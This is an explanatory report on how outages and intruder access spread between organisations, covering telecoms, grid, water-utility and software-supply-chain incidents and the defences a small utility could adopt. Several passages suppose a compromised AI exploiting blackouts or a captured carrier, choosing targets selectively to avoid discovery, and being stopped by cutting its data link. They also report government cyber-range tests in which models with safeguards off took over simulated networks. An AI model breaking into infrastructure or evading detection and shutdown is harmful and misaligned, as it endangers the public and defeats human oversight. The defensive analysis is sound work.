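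The electricity grid kept running, but the outage interrupted Interac, the network behind Canadian debit payments and many transfers between bank accounts. A contributor to the engineers' mailing list NANOG (2024) described Interac as "single homed", meaning that it connected to other networks through one carrier. A shop could be unable to take debit cards even if its terminal and its bank's systems were working and it used a different internet provider. Interac announced afterwards that it was adding a second supplier. Global News reported that the outage also affected health care and law enforcement.

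A mobile network that has partly failed can be more dangerous to someone making an emergency call than one that has shut down completely. A phone that cannot find its own network will normally place an emergency call through any other network in range. During the Rogers outage, however, the company's masts still had power and kept transmitting, so many phones stayed attached to a network that could not complete the call, and many customers could not reach the emergency number, 911. In the Iberian blackout the masts stopped transmitting, and the fallback worked better. Lusa's *Portugal* (2025) reports that the Portuguese regulator found the emergency number 112 severely restricted on fixed lines but still working wherever at least one mobile network was up.

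Rogers's engineers had a similar problem because they managed the network over the network itself. When the core failed, they lost their view of it and much of their ability to repair it remotely. The usual remedy is a separate management network that engineers can still use when the main one is down. This network is also a very attractive target for intruders, because anyone who gets into it can send commands to the whole system.

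### Viasat and the German wind turbines

Something like this happened to the satellite company Viasat on 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to the account Viasat published that March, intruders got in through remote-access equipment and reached the part of the network from which staff managed customers' modems. From there they sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at once, overwriting part of each modem's memory and leaving it unable to connect. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union later attributed the attack to Russia.

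The German manufacturer Enercon, which used the satellite link to monitor and control wind turbines, lost remote access to about 5,800 of them, with a combined capacity of around 11 GW. The turbines kept generating under their own automatic controls. Restoring the links took weeks because technicians had to replace equipment at many of the sites.

Both patterns occurred in this attack. The intruders' access spread within Viasat's network, from the remote-access equipment to the management system and then to the modems, but only the failure spread to the wind farms. Enercon lost a data link, and no public account describes the intruders sending a command to a turbine. The intruders could order a modem to overwrite its memory because the modem accepted commands from Viasat's management system. A turbine's controller takes commands from the turbine's operator, and control of the modem did not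 by itself provide the operator's credentials. Disabling the modems also cut the connection the intruders would have needed to reach the turbines.

The incident shows that the turbines could run for weeks without their remote link, but not that they were out of the intruders' reach. The intruders apparently wanted to cut communications in Ukraine, so the incident didn't test how well the turbine controllers would have resisted someone trying to operate them. An operator can run a similar check at Alder Falls by disconnecting the distant pumping station for an afternoon and seeing whether it keeps the tank full.

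### Data centres as customers and as a disturbance

Data centres draw large amounts of power from the grid and have backup power in case it fails. Batteries take over within a fraction of a second, and generators follow. In July 2024, a switch to backup power disturbed the grid in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres.

In January 2025, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability rules for the continent's grids, published a review of an incident in which about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres, left the grid almost at once. A fault on a high-voltage line had caused six brief voltage dips in less than 90 seconds, as equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service. Each dip was short enough for a data centre to stay connected through, but protection systems at many of the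 sites counted the dips and switched the sites to backup power after several in quick succession.

With that much demand gone, the grid had too much power, and its frequency and voltage rose. Operators lowered the voltage by switching out equipment that had been supporting it, and nobody else lost supply. The data centres had to reconnect by hand, which took hours. The lost demand was close to the 2,010 MW of generation that disconnected in Spain in the three main steps before the collapse, but the Virginian grid had room to absorb the loss, while the Spanish grid had almost none. The same reaction by data centres could therefore be harmless or serious, depending on the state of the grid at the time.

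NERC's main concern was that planners had mostly studied the sudden loss of large power stations and knew much less about the sudden loss of large customers. In September 2025 it followed up with a formal alert recommending that grid companies study how such customers behave during disturbances and set clearer conditions for connecting them. Grid companies and data centres need to agree how many voltage dips a data centre must tolerate and how gradually it should return to grid power, because batteries that protect the data centre can pass the shock to the grid.

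Nobody gained access to anything in Virginia, because only changes in voltage passed between the grid and the data centres.

The Iberian blackout suggests that cutting the electricity to the data centres an AI runs on would be a slow and unreliable way to stop it. Most large data centres in the region kept running on their own generators, so someone with access to the building would have to shut down the backup supply as well.

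Cutting the data link is much quicker. If the scheduling agent at Alder Falls calls a model in a distant data centre, the agent stops working as soon as the utility's internet connection goes down, while the PLCs keep running the pumps. Disconnection would be less effective against a model on the utility's own servers, because the model could still reach other systems on the local network.

### Control of a carrier

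Unlike the other physical couplings, telecoms carry some information that gives access to other systems. An intruder who controls a carrier's equipment may be able to see who communicates with whom, read unencrypted traffic and redirect traffic.

The best-documented case is Salt Typhoon, a series of intrusions that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said that the intruders had compromised several telecoms companies, stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information about court-ordered wiretaps. By the end of the year the White House had counted nine affected US carriers.

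In August 2025, the United States and a dozen other countries published a longer advisory. It describes intruders who focused on the large routers at the centre of carriers' networks and on those that connect carriers to their customers. The intruders also used compromised devices and trusted connections to move into other networks. This account, from governments that investigated the intrusions, is the strongest evidence that control, as well as failure, can spread between organisations over telecoms links.

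The advisory also names government, transport, lodging and military networks among the targets, but the evidence does not show that one intrusion spread through a carrier into all these sectors. The agencies report that the intruders had considerable success with publicly known flaws in network equipment, and an organisation with the same unpatched router as its carrier can be entered directly. The agencies do not say how many victims the intruders reached through a carrier and how many they entered separately. Neither document describes an intruder using a carrier to take control of a power grid or a water system, and neither reports a deliberate outage. The purpose was espionage, so the absence of sabotage is little evidence of whether sabotage was possible.

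The harm a captured carrier can do to a customer depends largely on how the customer secures its communications. Suppose a pumping station sends its readings unencrypted and accepts any command that arrives over the mobile network. Whoever controls the carrier could then send the control room false readings and perhaps run the pumps. If the station and control room encrypt their traffic and verify each other's identity, the carrier can still delay or block messages but can't read or forge them. At worst, it can cause a communications outage, which the station already has to be able to survive.

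Text-message sign-in codes are a less obvious exposure, because an intruder inside the carrier may be able to read them. If a utility uses these codes for its office accounts, the security of those accounts depends partly on a telephone company that it doesn't control. After the Salt Typhoon intrusions, CISA advised people at high risk to replace text-message codes with physical security keys or similar methods. Security keys are inexpensive and remove the dependence on the telephone company.

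### What a compromised AI would gain

A compromised AI could cause disruption through the electricity supply but gain very little else. It would first need control of something that can disturb the grid. Its speed would not help much once the power was off, because a phone mast with six hours of battery lasts six hours regardless of who caused the failure. The Iberian collapse took 33 seconds, which was already too fast for human operators to intervene, so the outcome depended on settings that engineers had chosen years earlier.

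A more realistic benefit to an intruder is that a blackout weakens the defenders. During a long outage, staff lose telephones and remote monitoring, crews are stuck in traffic and managers have more urgent problems than an unusual sign-in. In Portugal, the loss of networks also affected communications between emergency services and the authorities. An intruder already inside a system with backup power could use that time. But an AI that needs remote computers to run on, or a remote connection to its target, would often lose more from a blackout than it gained.

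For an AI trying to reach other systems, controlling a telecoms carrier is more useful than controlling a power station. The AI can collect information about thousands of organisations without interrupting any service, and it could sort through captured traffic far faster than human analysts. To enter each further system, it still has to find something that system will accept, such as an unencrypted command or a sign-in code. Alder Falls can't secure its carrier, but it can encrypt the link to the pumping station, give its staff security keys and keep the water tower full.

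## From office networks to industrial controls

An intruder in the office network at Alder Falls can read email, alter bills and lock the customer database, but none of this affects the flow of water. To start or stop a pump, the intruder has to send a command that a PLC will accept, and the PLCs are on the other side of the barrier between the utility's IT and its OT. Whether the intruder can control the pumps therefore depends largely on what that barrier lets through.

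Completely sealing the barrier between the office and plant networks is rarely practical. Managers want to know how much water the plant pumped yesterday, and the state regulator wants similar figures. Billing staff need meter readings, and fuel pipeline operators invoice each customer based on measured flow. All this information travels from the plant to the office, so a utility can in principle send it over a one-way link.

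Remote maintenance is harder to make safe, because the PLC contractor has to send commands into the plant, sometimes when nobody is on site.

Published standards for dividing networks specify where barriers should go, but they help only with known connections. A mobile modem that a contractor fitted to a pumping station years ago may not appear on any diagram. In two recent campaigns, in Poland and the United States, intruders reached many industrial controllers without going through an office network.

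### Four attacks on energy companies

The Polish attack takes up three rows here because its targets fared so differently.

| Attack | Entry | Control of OT | Physical effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Malicious email attachments, then stolen staff passwords | Yes, at three distribution companies | About 225,000 customers lost power | Crews restored power by hand within about six hours |
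| Ukraine, December 2016 | Office network of the national grid company; the first step is unclear | Yes, at one substation | Part of Kyiv lost power | Staff restored power by hand in little over an hour |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Password for an old remote-access account | No sign of it | The company shut its own pipeline | Restart after five days |
| Poland, December 2025: wind and solar farms | Remote-access equipment at each site | Yes, at about 30 sites | Grid companies lost remote control | Generation never stopped |
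| Poland, December 2025: large heat plant | Remote-access accounts with no second check | None reported, though intruders looked for industrial systems | None | Security software blocked the attack |
| Poland, December 2025: smaller heat plant | A wind farm, then a shared mobile network | Yes | A turbine and water treatment stopped | Staff reloaded the controllers from backups |

In 2016, the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, published the fullest public account of the 2015 attack. The intruders prepared for at least six months. They collected passwords in the office networks, entered the control networks over the companies' own remote connections, and then opened circuit breakers from the operators' control screens. The three companies used different control software, and the intruders learned to use all of it. No public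 evidence suggests that they entered one company through another.

Ukrainian crews knew how to run substations by hand, so the blackout was short. But the intruders had disabled devices that carried remote commands, and the companies still had reduced remote control two months later.

In 2016 the intruders used malware that sent commands directly to the substation, without anyone operating a control screen. The security company Dragos concluded in 2019 that the attack was also meant to disable protective equipment, so that restoring the power might cause physical damage. That part failed because of mistakes in the code, and the attack did less harm than the simpler one a year earlier.

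Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel that the US East Coast uses. A criminal group encrypted some of its office computers, and staff shut the whole pipeline about an hour after finding the ransom note. The company has said that it found no sign of the intruders in its OT. Joseph Blount, then its chief executive, told the US Senate that staff could not be sure of this on the morning of the attack. CNN, citing people briefed on the matter, reported that Colonial shut the pipeline because its billing system was down and it could not work out what to charge for the fuel it delivered. Both reasons may have played a part.

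Although the intruders' access seems to have stopped at the office network, the disruption spread to the pipeline and then to thousands of filling stations, partly because of panic buying. Colonial's barrier between IT and OT may have held throughout, but the company had no quick way to confirm this and possibly no way to keep pumping and bill customers later. A utility that can disconnect its plant from its office and keep running for a week is in a much better position, whoever the intruder is.

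### From a wind farm to a heat plant

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, describes the attacks as sabotage, with no sign of a ransom demand or of spying for its own sake.

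At the farms, the intruders damaged controllers in the substations that connect each site to the grid. Distribution companies lost their remote link to the farms, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating. CERT Polska found that the intruders' access also put generation at risk, but that the national grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped.

At the large heat plant, the intruders had stolen high-level accounts that let them move freely through the company's network. Suspicious activity there went back to March, although CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group was responsible. When the intruders launched a program to wipe the plant's computers, security software blocked it.

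The intruders seem to have entered the farms mostly through a shared weakness, since each farm had a similar remote-access device that anyone could reach from the internet. CERT Polska also notes that companies in the industry often reuse the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen password could have given access to several farms. This is hard to check because the intruders reset the devices and erased most of the logs.

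In August 2026 CERT Polska published a second report, *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, about a smaller heat plant that serves some 50,000 people. Intruders had attacked the plant on the same morning, reaching it through one of the wind farms.

Both sites exchanged data with the regional distribution company over a private mobile network, a part of a mobile operator's network set aside for one customer's devices. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* describes this shared network as the only relationship between the two sites. The network's settings allowed any device to contact any other, and the heat plant's device still had its factory password.

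The intruders first reached the plant on 18 December and spent about a week studying it. On the 29th they stopped several PLCs and set new passwords to lock the staff out. The steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. Staff began restoring the PLCs at about 7:30 a.m., while the intruders were still in the network, and reloaded the control programs from backups. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

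In this documented case, access spread between two separate organisations and ended in control of physical equipment. It stayed within the energy sector, but a water pumping station on the same private network, with the same settings and factory password, would have been just as reachable.

Some barriers held. The plant's firewall refused the intruders' login attempts on two days. Polish distribution companies also require generating sites to communicate with them through a simple serial link, which CERT Polska says made it harder to attack a distribution company from a farm. That requirement did not protect the other sites on the network. Nobody had set requirements for how the farms managed the mobile router behind the link, and the intruders used the router's management connection instead of the serial link.

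The case nearly went unnoticed. The plant was undergoing maintenance, so its managers assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and they reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. The investigation took more than three months, and The Record reports that it succeeded only because one router ran old software that kept its log through a factory reset. Other cases of spread could easily have been recorded as equipment faults.

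CERT Polska's first report suggests that the attackers were a group that others have linked to the FSB, Russia's security service. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* notes that some security companies suspected Sandworm, a different Russian group. According to The Record, the attack was formally attributed to the FSB in July 2026. The second report does not say who attacked the smaller plant, but the same group was probably responsible, since the two attacks shared a route and a date.

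### Volt Typhoon

An intruder can also get as far as the office network and wait. In February 2024, US agencies and their partners in four other countries reported that Volt Typhoon, a group they attribute to the Chinese state, had broken into the IT networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories. In some cases it had kept its access for at least five years.

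The stolen information was of little use for ordinary espionage. The US agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to move into OT and disrupt services in a crisis or war. At one water utility, the group spent nine months moving through the network and reached a server next to the OT. It also obtained files that could have helped it connect to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

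Dragos later described a smaller case in Littleton, Massachusetts, where intruders had access to the town's utility for more than 300 days before it removed them in late 2023. They had been collecting information about how the utility ran its electricity network. The utility also supplies water, so an intruder in its office network was close to two essential services without having to move to another company. Many small towns get both services from a single utility.

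These findings are strong evidence that a well-resourced state considers the route from office networks to industrial controls worth years of work, although none of them describes Volt Typhoon cutting off a service.

### The water campaign of July 2026

The intruders who attacked US water systems in July 2026 mostly reached the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) directly. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers*, which the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency issued on 30 July, covers reports from utilities in at least seven states over the previous few days. The intruders changed the PLCs' network addresses and passwords, which left operators unable to monitor the controllers or, in some cases, control them.

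Some utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, which is a common reason for boil-water notices. CISA (2026) confirmed the same day that the activity had led to such notices and to long periods of manual operation.

The Minnesota attack disabled controllers at more than 30 water systems, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack*. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, all of which were operating safely, according to a state official quoted in Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that the systems in CISA's July count were spread across at least 12 states and that, according to the agency,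 none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. That is hard to reconcile with flooding and boil-water notices, unless "significant" means a lasting or widespread loss of supply.

The FBI and EPA found that the harm at each utility depended on the PLC model, on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

Attackers usually got in through a PLC connected directly to a cellular modem, according to a CISA statement in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. In its July bulletin, CISA warned that even utilities with mature security should look for unrecorded modems installed by vendors or system integrators (companies that assemble and install control systems). A routine scan of a utility's known internet addresses can miss these modems because they connect through the mobile carrier.

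No public account of the campaign seems to describe an intruder moving from one utility to another. The FBI and EPA tell victims to check nearby devices for signs that intruders moved further, but only as a precaution, and they don't report finding any. The evidence points to a weakness the victims shared. Their PLCs were directly exposed to the internet, the FBI had seen the attacks only on two related models from one manufacturer, and the intruders made much the same changes at each victim.

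The FBI and EPA observed that outside contractors had provided several victims with similar network set-ups, and that this may let an intruder repeat a successful attack across many customers. On that evidence, the contractors repeated a weakness from town to town, but the intruders did not pass through the contractors' own computers. If the intruders turned out to have stolen a contractor's passwords or customer list, part of the campaign would count as spread of access. Other signs of spread would be a victim whose PLCs were not reachable from the internet, or a connection from another utility's network.

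The official notices from July do not name a culprit. Iran is suspected, partly because of an April joint advisory about an earlier campaign, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026). *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a memo to water companies mentioned Iran but presented no direct evidence linking it to the Minnesota attacks. Three weeks later, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still described Iran-linked groups only as suspects.

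In July, the FBI and EPA suggested that utilities protect their modems by moving them to isolated arrangements, such as a private mobile network. Nine days later, CERT Polska published its finding that intruders had used such a network to get from a wind farm to a heat plant. It believes that the settings responsible are common in other countries too. The American advice is still an improvement on leaving a PLC open to the whole internet. But if a contractor moves all forty-one of its customers onto one private network and lets every device contact every other, it removes a weakness the towns share but gives intruders a way to get from one town's system to another's. CERT Polska recommends blocking contact between devices by default and trusting a private mobile network no more than the internet.

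### The argument from plant differences

Some engineers doubt that attacks like these can grow into something much worse. Michael Assante and Robert M. Lee set out part of the reasoning in a 2015 paper for the SANS Institute. After breaking into an industrial network, an attacker who wants a particular physical result must develop and test a second attack for that plant. This is difficult because each plant has its own equipment, settings and safety devices, and few people understand both computer intrusion and the physical process. If the controls fail anyway, operators can often work by hand.

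The incidents give this argument some support, with the failed second aim of the 2016 attack in Ukraine a good example. At the smaller Polish heat plant, the intruders could not connect to some motor drives, most likely because the plant had not configured them as the intruders expected. At some of the wind farms, control computers survived because they did not use the usual password.

But the amount of knowledge an attack needs depends on its aim. Wrecking a turbine in a controlled way takes a lot of engineering knowledge, while stopping its controller or changing a password takes very little. The 2015 intruders could rely on the engineering already built into the operators' screens. Plants also differ less than the argument implies, since contractors install the same design many times and reuse the passwords. Differences between plants are a modest obstacle to causing outages of hours or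 days, but a much greater one to causing lasting physical damage.

### AI systems in simulated networks

AI most clearly weakens the claim that expertise is scarce. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on OT. The model got stuck in the range's IT sections, so its failure was weak evidence about its industrial skills.

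AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model soon completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10. These were small networks without active defences, and the model already had access when it began. The results show that a model can carry an attack from office systems to industrial ones when nobody is trying to stop it.

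AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, without planting a route to the target. It simulates the office and research network of an invented company and has no industrial equipment. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers AISI's tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra obtained administrator control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

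Human intruders spent at least six months preparing in Ukraine and more than a week at the Polish heat plant. If one attempt on a real network also cost $168, trying all forty-one of the PLC contractor's customers would cost about $6,900. The figure could be well above or below that, but labour no longer looks like much of a limit on the office-network part of such an attack.

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run network. Its computers had automated security software, but no staff were watching for intruders. Such staff would have had most of a day to notice GPT-6.2 Astra at work. One Windows security feature was off, and the systems lacked recent patches. An error in the router settings also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had built the range with a specialist security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre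 had helped review the design. The router error remained despite their expertise, so a small water utility should assume that its own network has a few segmentation mistakes too.

Results from the consultancy Booz Allen bear more directly on plant differences. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the company's isolated OT laboratory. The models worked on unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and in one case got from a compromised outer device to the control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells security services, so it has an interest in alarming results. Moving equipment in a laboratory is also much simpler than predicting how a whole waterworks will respond. Even so, unfamiliar equipment evidently did not delay the models for long.

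Zero Energy has no industrial part and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, so neither range shows whether an AI could get through a hardened office network and then take over a plant while staff were fighting back. The results also do not affect the sceptics' argument about manual operation, since staff can still turn on a pump that has a working hand switch, however capable the intruder is.

The number of people available limits manual operation. Suppose an intruder locks the PLCs in all forty-one towns on the same night, and each of the contractor's three engineers needs half a day to restore one town's PLCs. The last town would get its controls back after about seven working days, and its staff would have to run the pumps by hand until then. The Polish heat plant avoided a long wait because it had backups of its control programs and people on site who could load them. Alder Falls could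 arrange the same with some storage and a few days of training.

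## Software updates and remote management tools

The barrier between office and plant at Alder Falls has to let in some software from outside. Security software on the utility's computers automatically downloads new files from its manufacturer several times a day. The PLC contractor can use a remote management tool to install programs on the control-room computers and restart them. An intruder who controls either supplier can use the access the utility already allows that supplier, without having to break through the barrier.

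Software updates and remote management tools are among the strongest couplings between organisations. They carry code or commands, which can transfer control. Customers trust these channels in advance, so they don't examine each update. The channels also reach customers with nothing else in common. A port, a hospital and a water utility may all run the same monitoring program, although no pipe or cable connects them.

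### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya began making computers in Ukraine unusable. It entered through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies there used to file their taxes. ESET (2017), a Slovak security company, found a backdoor (a hidden way in) inside one of M.E.Doc's legitimate modules, and thought it very unlikely that the attackers could have added it without the program's source code. The backdoor was in three updates between April and June, and it collected each company's official registration number, so the attackers could identify whose network they had reached.

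The update reached only M.E.Doc's customers. From there, NotPetya infected other computers on the same networks, according to The Hill's *NotPetya installed on Ukrainian computers came with an email harvesting backdoor*. It spread automatically, using a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March and the passwords of administrators who had signed in to infected machines. One computer without the fix could therefore expose others that had it. ESET's researchers had reported a few days before the article that victims outside Ukraine had private network connections to Ukrainian branches or business partners.

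The shipping company Maersk lost nearly all of its global IT infrastructure to NotPetya, according to OODA Loop. Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired* traced the infection to one computer in Odesa, where a local manager had asked for M.E.Doc to be installed. Maersk's chairman said staff had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days. They could rebuild the company's directory of accounts only because a power cut in Ghana had kept one copy offline when NotPetya struck.

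Other victims had little in common except doing business in Ukraine. Security Affairs lists the country's central bank, the Russian oil company Rosneft, the advertising group WPP and the law firm DLA Piper. Merck stopped making some drugs, Reckitt Benckiser's production lines halted, and the food company Mondelez reported a 5% drop in quarterly sales, according to Fortune (2017). Staff at Chernobyl measured radiation by hand. Ukraine's national grid company also had infected office computers but said the electricity supply was unaffected.

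The usual estimate of the total damage is $10 billion. Greenberg attributed it to a White House assessment, which Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to the president, confirmed to him. The government has not published the calculation. The official statement of February 2018, in which the White House blamed Russia, mentioned only "billions of dollars", as Insurance Journal (2018) reported. Six large victims put their losses at:

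- Merck: $870 million
- FedEx, mostly through its subsidiary TNT Express: $400 million
- Saint-Gobain: $384 million
- Maersk: $300 million
- Mondelez: $188 million
- Reckitt Benckiser: $129 million

These add up to about $2.3 billion. Hundreds of other companies would have to account for the rest, which is possible, but the evidence supports "billions" much better than "ten billion".

In its earnings report, as quoted by Security Affairs, Maersk attributed its loss to "significant business interruption", although Fortune (2018) described the loss as the cost of replacing computers. Maersk's ships could still sail, but its ports had trouble working out which containers to load.

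NotPetya is the clearest case of access spreading across sectors through a supplier. But nobody directed it after its release, and all it did was destroy the machines it reached. Destroying office computers at a bank, a port and a drug factory requires no knowledge of how those businesses work.

### SolarWinds and the difference between reach and control

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that IT staff use to monitor their networks. In 2020, intruders altered Orion while the company's systems were assembling it. SolarWinds unknowingly sent the altered version to customers as a routine update between March and June. The security company FireEye discovered the operation that December while investigating a break-in to its own network. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

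The number of organisations shrinks at each step:

- About 33,000 customers used Orion.
- Fewer than 18,000 installed an altered version, by SolarWinds's estimate.
- The intruders went further at nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to the White House in February 2021.

The intruders followed up at roughly one in 165 of the organisations that had installed their code. The altered program waited up to two weeks and then reported which network it was in. The intruders picked the networks that interested them and worked in them largely by hand, searching for accounts, reading email and in some cases forging sign-in tokens.

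The electricity industry shows how counting installations can overstate the intruders' control. NERC, the North American grid reliability body, said in April 2021 that about a quarter of the utilities sharing data with it had installed the altered software, a few of them on OT networks. However, no public account describes the intruders operating any utility's equipment.

Defences explain some of the gap. CISA told a US senator in 2021 that a firewall blocking the Orion server's outgoing connections would have neutralised the altered program, and that it had seen this work on some networks. But most of the gap probably came from the intruders' choices. They were spies with limited skilled staff, and every further break-in risked exposing the whole operation.

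A capable AI would make attackers less limited by how many staff they have. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 in AISI's tests. At that price, one attempt on each of 18,000 customers would cost about $3 million, which a state could easily afford.

An AI would still risk exposure. If each break-in had an independent 1% chance of discovery, the chance that somebody noticed at least one would be about 63% after 100 break-ins and almost 100% after 18,000. That would give an AI a reason to be selective if it wanted to stay hidden, but not if it wanted to do as much damage as possible in a single night. The SolarWinds numbers are therefore little reassurance about such an attack.

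### Kaseya

A managed service provider runs other companies' computers, and its customers are often small businesses with no IT staff. Many providers use a remote management product from the American company Kaseya. On 2 July 2021, the criminal group REvil broke into some of the servers on which providers ran this product and used them to encrypt the customers' computers.

Kaseya said the attack affected fewer than 60 of its direct customers and, through them, up to 1,500 businesses. Most were small, but the Swedish grocery chain Coop had to close most of its roughly 800 shops because a supplier used Kaseya's software to manage its tills. The attack also affected several schools in New Zealand.

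The attack combined two patterns. The providers' servers shared a weakness, so the intruders could enter each server directly, without controlling Kaseya itself. Access then spread from each provider to its customers, about 25 businesses per provider on average.

The intruders did not have to study each business, because encrypting files works much the same everywhere. They caused damage almost immediately after gaining access, as had happened with NotPetya. Within hours, Kaseya shut down its own hosted service and told providers to switch off their servers, which probably saved most of the 800,000 to one million small businesses that its customers managed.

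### The CrowdStrike fault of July 2024

The best measurement of how fast a trusted update can spread comes from an accident at the security company CrowdStrike. Its software runs partly in the kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, where a fault can stop the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty file of detection settings, which it withdrew 78 minutes later. By then, about 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed, according to Microsoft, an average of roughly 109,000 a minute.

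Microsoft estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike update affected less than 1% of all Windows machines, but CrowdStrike's main customers include large organisations that provide essential services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call centres in several US states had trouble taking calls. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

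Repairs took far longer than the faulty update took to spread. Many machines crashed each time they restarted, before they could download the corrected file, so technicians had to fix them one at a time. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were back online on 25 July, six days after the update.

Nobody gained access to anything through the accident, so it shows only how far an update can spread. A malicious update would probably spread further, because if it caused no visible trouble it could keep spreading for longer than 78 minutes.

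CrowdStrike already tested new versions of its program on its own computers first and let customers stay a version or two behind. These safeguards did not cover settings files, which went to everyone at once, so the computers of customers who had chosen an older version crashed too. After the accident, CrowdStrike added checks before release and began sending these files out in stages, starting with its own systems and customers who volunteer to get them early. It also let customers decide when to receive them. Microsoft began working with security companies to let their products run outside the kernel, so that a similar fault would be less likely to crash the whole machine.

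### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. Each website's operator or hosting firm installs PHP and decides when to update it. Unlike with Orion or CrowdStrike's product, no company can send an update to every copy.

On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers had nicknamed PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that funds much of the work on PHP, admits in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that a developer had found signs of one problem in 2024. At the time, nobody knew how an attacker could use it, and the security team could not agree on a fix. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day,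 which suggests that attackers with similar tools could have found it too.

The websites shared the PHP flaws, but the flaws gave attackers no route from one website to the next. The lack of a common operator also slowed repair. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell whether they had installed it.

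Attackers began trying to exploit PHP2Shell before it was announced, after word had leaked. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions within a day (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any succeed by then. Japanese banks and airlines took some services offline as a precaution.

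Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, says the harm was smaller than many had feared mainly because the biggest web hosts had received the fixes before the public release and the flaws were hard to exploit. On 26 October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported 35 successful attacks on one researcher's honeypots (decoy servers), which the researcher had set up to favour the attackers. The security firm Trail of Bits had a much more reliable attack but had not released it.

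That relatively good news dates from late October. On 4 November, the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described a new attack that "ravages servers". *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws later that month, one of them left by an incomplete October repair. Operators who had rushed to update in October therefore had to update again.

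The direct danger to a water utility is modest, because PHP is more likely to run its bill-payment page than its pumps.

### Energy equipment that manufacturers can reach

Solar panels connect to the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. Manufacturers can often monitor inverters and update their software over the internet, through a central cloud service. Whoever controls such a service may be able to change the behaviour of equipment at thousands of separately owned sites.

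The debate in Europe is mostly about China. Chinese companies have supplied about 70% of Europe's inverters in recent years, according to the Reuters report *Analysis-EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears* (Abnett, Twidale and Chestney, June 2026). S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) puts the share above 80%. Christoph Podewils, who heads the European Solar Manufacturing Council, told the German broadcaster DW that control of about 10 GW would be enough to cause major disruption. A handful of Chinese manufacturers supplied the hardware for more than 220 GW, so 10 GW is less than 5% of the capacity that uses their equipment.

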